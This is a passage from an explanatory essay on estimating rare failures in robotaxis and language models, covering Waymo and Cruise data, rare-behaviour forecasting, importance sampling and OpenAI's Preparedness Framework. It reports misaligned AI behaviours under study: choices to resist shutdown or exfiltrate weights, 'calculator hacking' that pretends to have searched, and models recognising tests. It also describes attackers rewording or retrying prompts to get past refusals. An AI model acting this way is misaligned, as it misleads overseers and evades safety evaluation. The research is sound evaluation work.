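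The calculation also assumes that the human death rate and the cars stay the same. According to RAND, the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but had risen to 1.12 by 2015. Lorenzo Strigini, whose work on software dependability appears in the previous section, made the point about the cars in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He thought RAND's conclusion was right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident, provided the system and its use stay the same. A developer that keeps updating its software does not strictly meet that condition.

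### What Waymo has measured

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The data on its own cars come from reports that the federal regulator requires. The human data come from police records and traffic estimates, which Waymo's researchers weight towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The researchers exclude freeway driving from both sets of data.

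About a third of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They don't do this for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers slightly. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars collide after 100 miles each, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles driven. The per-vehicle rate is the one to compare with a robotaxi's.

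| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human figures as known. The reductions have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. In its update through December 2025, which covered about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82%. Waymo's 2025 peer-reviewed study, which covered 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figure is now 93%.

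The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The gain was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169. Figures for single cities are less reliable when few crashes were expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where the expected number was about ten, so that result is much better evidence.

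The count of three serious crashes may also rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the severity, and it lists crashes without a report as unknown. Two more serious crashes would reduce the improvement from 95% to 91%. The comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its driving contributed.

*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, from thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports several objections to the comparison from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group. Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer passengers can be hurt, and Waymo's total mileage is a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023. Waymo replies that its counts include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury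 crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the difference. Waymo is right that its small share of national mileage matters little statistically, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes its own fleet has had.

It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare against. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, distracted or exhausted, and Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo responds that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Even if a correction halved the benchmark from 58 expected serious crashes to 29, Waymo's three would still be a reduction of about 90%.

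Waymo acknowledges that none of this supports a conclusion about deaths yet. Its 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's test requires a record without a death, and Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category. RAND's benchmark also covers freeways and rural roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's own simulator. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million near the end of 2027.

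### Releasing cars in stages

A 100-car test fleet would take more than a decade to cover the distance Waymo drove with paying passengers, so most of this evidence exists only because regulators let the company begin without it. The usual compromise is to release in stages. Developers start with a trained driver who takes over when the car makes a mistake, and engineers then work out whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's approach to a new area includes trials on a closed course and phased testing on public roads. Waymo left faster roads until later, and by November 2026 it had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

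The method works because minor crashes are far more common than deaths. After its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report. If the software had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers at every level of severity, then at the human rates used above, those miles would have led to about 38 injury crashes and a 10% chance of a death. The company would have had a clear warning, probably before anyone died, and could have stopped.

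That reasoning assumes that minor and severe crashes have roughly the same causes, which can stop being true at each new stage. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has too few miles on them, so 271.3 million miles on city streets are weak evidence of how a car behaves at 65 miles an hour beside a road crew.

Staged release also puts some people at risk to gather evidence that mostly benefits others, and pedestrians did not agree to take part. It is defensible for cars because one crash harms few people, the operator can take the fleet off the road, and waiting also leads to injuries. If robotaxis do prevent four out of five injury crashes, a year's delay means those crashes still happen. Waymo cites a separate RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

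The pathogen case from the first section lacks the most important of these features. Releasing a model to 1% of its users reduces the chance of a catastrophe during the trial about a hundredfold, but the catastrophe would be just as large. A trial with no failures also gives almost no evidence about a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per use, and the first failure would come too late to improve the next stage.

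### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her. It then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath, and she was seriously injured, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise traced this forward movement to the software that detects collisions and reported the defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA said the software could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash.

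California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later said the reasons included its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise stopped driverless rides in every market and that its chief executive resigned. A law firm that Cruise hired found no intent to deceive but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

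Average crash rates alone might not have justified the suspension. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur as often as once in 10 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. That is 0.1 per million miles, compared with Waymo's figure of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco. A fleet with this fault could therefore still have been safer overall than the human drivers around it. But a regulator that allows a staged release relies on the operator to report what goes wrong, and the DMV had less reason to trust the rest of Cruise's record once the company had left out the worst part of a crash.

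### One fault in every car

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. Every Cruise car with that software was liable to drag someone after a collision in the same situation, whereas if a human driver panics and does this, the next driver will probably do something else.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a software defect shared by 3,871 Waymo vehicles. On 19 April 2026, five of the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled all 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and finished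 by 29 June. Because the vehicles shared the defect, Waymo could fix them all with new software in two weeks, whereas no one could retrain 3,871 human drivers in that time.

The repair did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Waymo recorded eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It has no permanent fix yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

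NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier repair worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but that most of the violations came after the update. A software fault counts as correctable only once someone has shown that the correction works, which requires more miles of driving.

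Shared faults also weaken the statistics. The twelve cars of 19 April and 18 May are closer to two observations than to twelve, just as ten paraphrases of one prompt are not ten independent tests. If a fleet causes an average of ten deaths a year in independent crashes, most years will have between 4 and 16 deaths. If the deaths instead come a hundred at a time, about nine years in ten will have none, and roughly once a decade a hundred or more people will die. The rate per mile is the same in both cases, but several years without a death would be weak evidence against the second pattern. The Poisson intervals in Waymo's comparison are based on something like the first.

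The worst credible event then grows with the fleet. Kalra and Paddock list cyberattacks among the new risks of driverless cars. An attack or a faulty update that made one in ten of Waymo's 4,488 cars crash within an hour would cause about 450 crashes, roughly the number of airbag crashes expected from human drivers over the entire 271.3 million miles. A limit on deaths per mile does not prevent such an event, so a regulator would also have to limit how many cars receive new software at once and require a way to stop them all safely.

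## Language-model failures too rare to appear in tests

All users of a chatbot talk to copies of the same model, so they are exposed to the same faults, much as the cars in a robotaxi fleet are. Developers can easily miss a rare fault before release because they test far fewer prompts than users will send. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. A test of 5,000 prompts would have a 99.5% chance of missing the fault, and a billion requests would then produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. By the rule for zero-failure tests, 5,000 safe answers support an upper limit of about 600 dangerous answers per million requests.

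Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument about flight software also applies to language models, but here testers have an extra kind of evidence. A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe answers, and testers can estimate the chance of an unsafe answer even when the prompt usually gets a safe one. Several research groups have used such estimates to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

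### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A query with a probability of 0.1% will nearly always pass a test that takes one answer per query, but it is far more dangerous than a query with a probability of one in a billion. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The team, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict how high those probabilities would be.

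They start with a test set of, say, 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each one. They then convert each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They keep the ten highest scores and work out S, the share of queries that score at least that high, for each of the ten. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, suggests that at the top end the logarithm of S often falls along a straight line:

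ln S = aψ + b.

An ordinary least-squares fit gives a, which is negative, and b. In a deployment of n queries, the worst one should be roughly as extreme as the top 1 in n. Setting S = 1/n gives its score,

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, a one-third drop in the exponent. The line then predicts 10⁻²·⁶⁷ for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ for the worst of 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly not have shown it.

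To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training to write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. To test it on misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or move the model's own weights elsewhere.

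The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| What the researchers forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query (misuse) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (misuse, from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.0 |
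| Chance of at least one failure (misuse, from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

A minority of very large misses accounts for much of the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecast of the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to predict misuse at 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference matters for safety because a forecast that is too low falsely reassures developers.

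Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes little compute to calculate. But real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full answers and counted any that contained the key term. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of about 1.5, so the simpler measure does not seem to have made the method look more accurate than it is.

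The longest forecasts covered deployments about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than a 1,000-query test, twice the range they checked. In the example above, the worst query would have a 50% chance of producing the behaviour in a deployment of about 2.4 billion queries. If the exponent shrank by a quarter instead of a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the deployment would need about a trillion queries to reach the same chance. An error of this size would not be surprising in a line fitted to ten points.

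### Searching where failures cluster

Some decisions require an accurate failure rate, but measuring a low rate by random sampling takes many answers. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million. Engineers call the corresponding success rate of 99.999% "five nines".

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found a way to measure reliability with fewer answers when failures cluster. They took nine school maths problems, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version several times, and the majority answer counted. The failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math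 came from versions with a ratio of one cup of water, because the model needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons.

The search begins with random versions of a problem. After each round, it makes the names and numbers from the versions the model failed more likely to appear in the next. By the tenth round, it draws mostly versions likely to cause failures, with some random ones mixed in as a precaution. A correction then removes the bias. If the search draws a version 50 times as often as random sampling would, a failure on that version counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

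Random sampling needed 156 times as many inferences as the search to reach an equally precise estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when the model answered by majority vote over 16 answers and each vote counted as one inference. With a vote over four answers, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. Voting removes random slips and leaves systematic mistakes, which are the ones that cluster. In the other combinations of model and problem, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold.

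The failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured to within about 1% were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, which is ten to a hundred times the 0.001% allowed by five nines. The algorithm also learns only from failures, so it keeps sampling as before until a round produces one. Some pairs of model and problem had no failures in a million trials. For these, the researchers could report only an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, which ordinary random sampling would also have given.

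Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They needed only 500 samples to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they can only query.

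Another technique reaches rare events in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study extremely long, repetitive answers. An algorithm sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, generates similar prompts and repeats the process with a higher length threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The technique needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The technique also needs a way to measure how close each answer is to the failure being studied. Length works for overlong answers, but a refusal to help with a pathogen may not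 show how close the model came to helping.

### Producing realistic examples of rare behaviour

Importance sampling is reliable only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *PosteriorBench*, to check this. They drew a billion short answers from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. A program labelled each answer for seven behaviours recognisable from the text, such as profanity or a Chinese character. The benchmark uses 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Even the rarest pair has hundreds of genuine examples to compare with the artificial ones each method produces. The researchers scored each method on whether its examples were realistic and covered the full range of real ones.

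The baseline was plain fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained a copy of the model on genuine examples of the behaviour. Collecting these examples is slow, because a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes an average of 100,000 answers to find once. Earlier papers had proposed training methods in which the copy learns from its own attempts as it improves. Xun and colleagues tested five of them: GFlowNet fine-tuning, contrastive twist learning, generation with distributional control, and two versions of f-DPG. None beat the baseline overall. GFlowNet's examples were slightly more realistic at its largest budget, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most of the bad results came from the rarest behaviours, where the methods found few examples to learn from.

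Methods that need less compute, such as asking another model to write a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning matched their results after about a million. Adjusting the model's activations, as Angell and colleagues do, worked for some behaviours but always failed for others, including mentioning goblins.

These shortcomings also make estimates of the failure rate inaccurate. With 960 samples each, the best prompt-writing methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and fine-tuning at its largest budget by a factor of about four. Samplers that matched the real behaviour poorly mostly gave estimates that were too low, because they missed whole types of failure and so left them out of the total.

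Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that only an AI judge could recognise. One of them, direct encouragement of suicide, occurred in about one in 4,500 answers to an ordinary question about how to excel in life. Every method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main benchmark. The models were small and the settings simple, and a method that fails here might still do well on particular behaviours. But there is no obvious reason why a subtle failure in a larger model would be easier to imitate.

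Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied even lower probabilities, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, in tiny models with one to four layers. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method known to overestimate may be better for auditing catastrophic risks than a more accurate one, because missing a real failure is worse than raising a false alarm.

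### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Most safety benchmarks take one answer per prompt, which can be misleading. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured the effect with far fewer repetitions. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and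 hardly at all for the 15 prompts about self-harm. Some of the changes came from the judge, since two judges agreed on only 89% of labels. Larsen also found changes at temperature zero, where the output should in theory be fixed.

In the same data, about three-quarters of the prompts got the same label all 20 times. Repeated answers to one prompt are therefore strongly correlated, and a hundred of them give much less information about other prompts than a hundred answers to different prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* treats each repeated run as an independent trial and acknowledges that correlation would make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

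Survey statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. If a tester collects n answers, m for each prompt, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of r, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 20 prompts and finds no failures. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 40, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.15% to about 7%. Running each prompt a million times would hardly change this, because the effective sample size for 20 prompts with that correlation can't exceed 20/0.5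 = 40.

To learn about prompts in general, a tester needs to test more prompts. If 5% of real prompts always fail, a random set of 20 will contain none of them 36% of the time, however often the tester runs each one. The tester also has to assume a value for r, since a test without failures gives no way to measure it. Repeated runs are still the right way to find out how risky a particular prompt is, which is what Jones and colleagues need.

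### Different users and real traffic

A model's failure rate differs between users. Zhao, borrowing from traditional software engineering, argues that reliability depends on the *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of request occurs in a particular user's work. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about drug interactions and on 0.001% of everything else. A pharmacist who asks about interactions half the time will see a failure rate of about 0.5%. Someone who asks about them once in a thousand questions will see a rate of about 0.002%, which is 250 times lower. If most users are like the second person, the average will look excellent even though the pharmacist gets a wrong answer about once every 200 questions. Anyone setting a target for a cumulative harm therefore has to specify whether it applies to the average user or to the worst-affected group.

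Zhao also separates tests that look for faults from tests that support a decision to accept a system. A search for faults favours difficult or suspicious cases, so its failure rate can't be applied to normal use without a correction. For example, Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 Thinking violated the rules on 0.0559% of OpenAI's internal safety tests, which would mean over 500 violations per million queries. That estimate holds only for queries like those in the tests, and ordinary traffic may contain far fewer that are likely to lead a model to break the rules.

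OpenAI has tried to address this problem by testing models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic to check how accurate the predictions were. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

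The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This is a considerable improvement for frequent, correctable failures. Across all 20 categories, however, the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

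The simulation also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, and they say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

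Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when its input resembles a test, a larger test of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how often it fails in tests, rather than in real use.

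Even this method can miss the rarest failures because it simulates too few conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked.

### Users who search for the worst prompt

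All of these rates assume that people write prompts without knowing which ones work. An attacker can try again, and small changes in wording can have large effects. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, with no attempt to break the safeguards. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and 19% for the most effective rewording, so an attacker who found that rewording would need about five attempts on average instead of about a million.

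An attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly, even without improving the prompt. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts, which a simple program can make. To estimate the harm from misuse, a developer therefore has to know how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices. Limiting repeated requests may reduce the danger as much as lowering the failure rate would.

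Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. Their queries all came from one fixed process, so the forecasts cover many people trying similar things but not someone who learns from each refusal. They suggest using the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries as a warning that the model is getting close to a failure. This would pick up changes in what attackers try, if the developer can estimate the probabilities quickly enough.

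Developers also search for prompts that cause failures, either by hand or with an optimisation program. If they find a prompt that causes a failure 19% of the time, the worst prompt does so at least that often. A search that finds nothing gives no upper bound on the worst prompt's failure rate, because the search may have covered the wrong prompts or stopped too early. Jones and colleagues note that searches also sometimes find failures so unusual that no real user would ever trigger them.

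### Low estimates and one-shot harms

For a cumulative harm, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is often good enough, because the developer can correct it using live traffic. Deployment simulation suits such estimates best, and importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to measure failures that testers already know about.

For a one-shot harm, the most useful result is probably a forecast of how many queries it will take before a first failure becomes likely. An alarming forecast is a good reason to delay a release or restrict access even if it could be wrong by a factor of 50, but a reassuring forecast with the same error is much weaker support for going ahead.

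The billion-use system from the first section needed a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per use. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is below that rate. For one of the 25 rewordings of the request, the probability was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. Brute-force sampling could not have confirmed the lower estimate, and the results of Xun and colleagues suggest that if it is wrong, it is probably too low.

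A failure can also be unrelated to anything testers have seen. Suppose a model gives dangerous help only when a prompt contains one unusual phrase. The ten worst queries in an ordinary test would not help testers find that phrase. A search for clusters would never find its first failure, and a simulation would miss it unless somebody had already used the phrase. Extrapolation works when the worst cases are more extreme versions of those already observed, and no amount of clean data can establish that they are. To rule out a one-shot failure, a developer needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to do the harm or that a separate safeguard would block the answer.

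## OpenAI's rule of tracking only sudden or irreparable harms

AI companies describe how they gather this kind of evidence in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what safeguards it requires before release. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, the levels of model ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. The company argues that a model below the threshold can't do the harm, and that its safeguards would stop the harm once a model is above it.

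No company can track every conceivable harm, so it needs a rule for choosing a few. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in 2023, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that there is a traceable causal path from the AI to the harm. It must be measurable, through tests of the model's ability that closely track the potential for harm. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must be "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not possible with the tools of about 2021, at least on that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable".

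### What the "or" lets in

OpenAI's fifth criterion covers severe harms that either are felt immediately or are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The examples below assume that the total damage is large enough to count as severe.

| Example | Felt at once? | Repairable? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack kills thousands of people in a day | Yes | No | Yes |
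| A cyberattack stops a country's payments for a week, and banks restore them from backups | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| AI systems take over AI research step by step, until people can no longer regain control | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbots give millions of people slightly wrong tax advice for years | No | Yes | No |

Only the tax advice fails OpenAI's criterion, which is wider than the first section's definition of a one-shot catastrophic harm. That definition requires the harm to come from a single failure and be beyond repair. OpenAI's criterion also includes sudden damage that people can repair and slow damage that they can't, however many failures caused it.

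The wider rule makes sense because a pandemic takes months to kill most of its victims, and a company that tracked only immediate harms might leave it out. But the definition applies "once" an outcome is "realized", and it is hard to say when that happens for a gradual harm. Suppose an influence operation uses a model to write millions of messages and changes the result of an election. The harm is gradual and perhaps reversible if the outcome is the slow shift in opinion, but the election result arrives in one night, and in most countries nobody can undo it for years.

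### The risks that OpenAI tracks

Three categories met the criteria in April 2025. Each has a High threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also requires them during development.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
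| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |

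Some of these risks are partly cumulative. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI is concerned that a model could multiply the volume of existing attacks. A hospital can often recover from one ransomware attack, but many thousands of extra attacks a year could cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Investigators could count those attacks and compare them with earlier years. The Critical level is closer to a one-shot harm, since a single new attack might disable a power grid or a military system.

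OpenAI lists AI self-improvement because it considers a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities "potentially irremediable". It fears that new dangers would appear faster than it could find and control them. Faster research does not injure anyone by itself, so the path to harm is longer than in a chemical attack.

OpenAI no longer tracks nuclear and radiological weapons, the most obvious source of one-shot harm. It moved them to a list of "research categories", areas that don't meet all five criteria but that it continues to study. It said that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A company's list of tracked risks therefore partly reflects what the company can test, and it may omit a risk whose worst outcome would be among the most severe.

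### Why persuasion was dropped

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version left it out, even as a research category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems it causes need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It chose to address persuasion through its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its instructions for model behavior, and its investigations of influence operations. It also supported technical standards and state laws for labelling AI-made content.

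The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz argued that society could not be expected to cope with such content, even if people prepared for it. Mowshowitz also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the decision, though a chatbot's opinion adds little to the argument. Its response was that the reasoning was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be restored at least as a research category.

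The need for a response from society is the weaker of OpenAI's two reasons. OpenAI tracks biology even though pandemics also need such a response, and its guidelines for a model with Critical biological ability include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness.

The other reason is stronger, but OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. It refers to its definition of severe harm, so the number of deaths or the economic loss may have mattered more than the speed of the harm. Measurement is another likely obstacle, because OpenAI wants tests that closely track the severe harm itself. Researchers could show one group arguments written by the model and another group arguments written by professional campaigners. With about 1,560 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who end up agreeing. But it would be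 hard to work out whether a five-point rise in an experiment could lead to thousands of deaths.

This argument doesn't explain why persuasion is absent from the research categories, which exist for risks that OpenAI can't yet measure well. Mowshowitz's most practical objection, in the LessWrong version of the same essay, is that a company has to evaluate a risk long before it becomes a problem. If nobody measures persuasion while it is weak, there will be no earlier results to show how fast it is growing.

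### How persuasion returned

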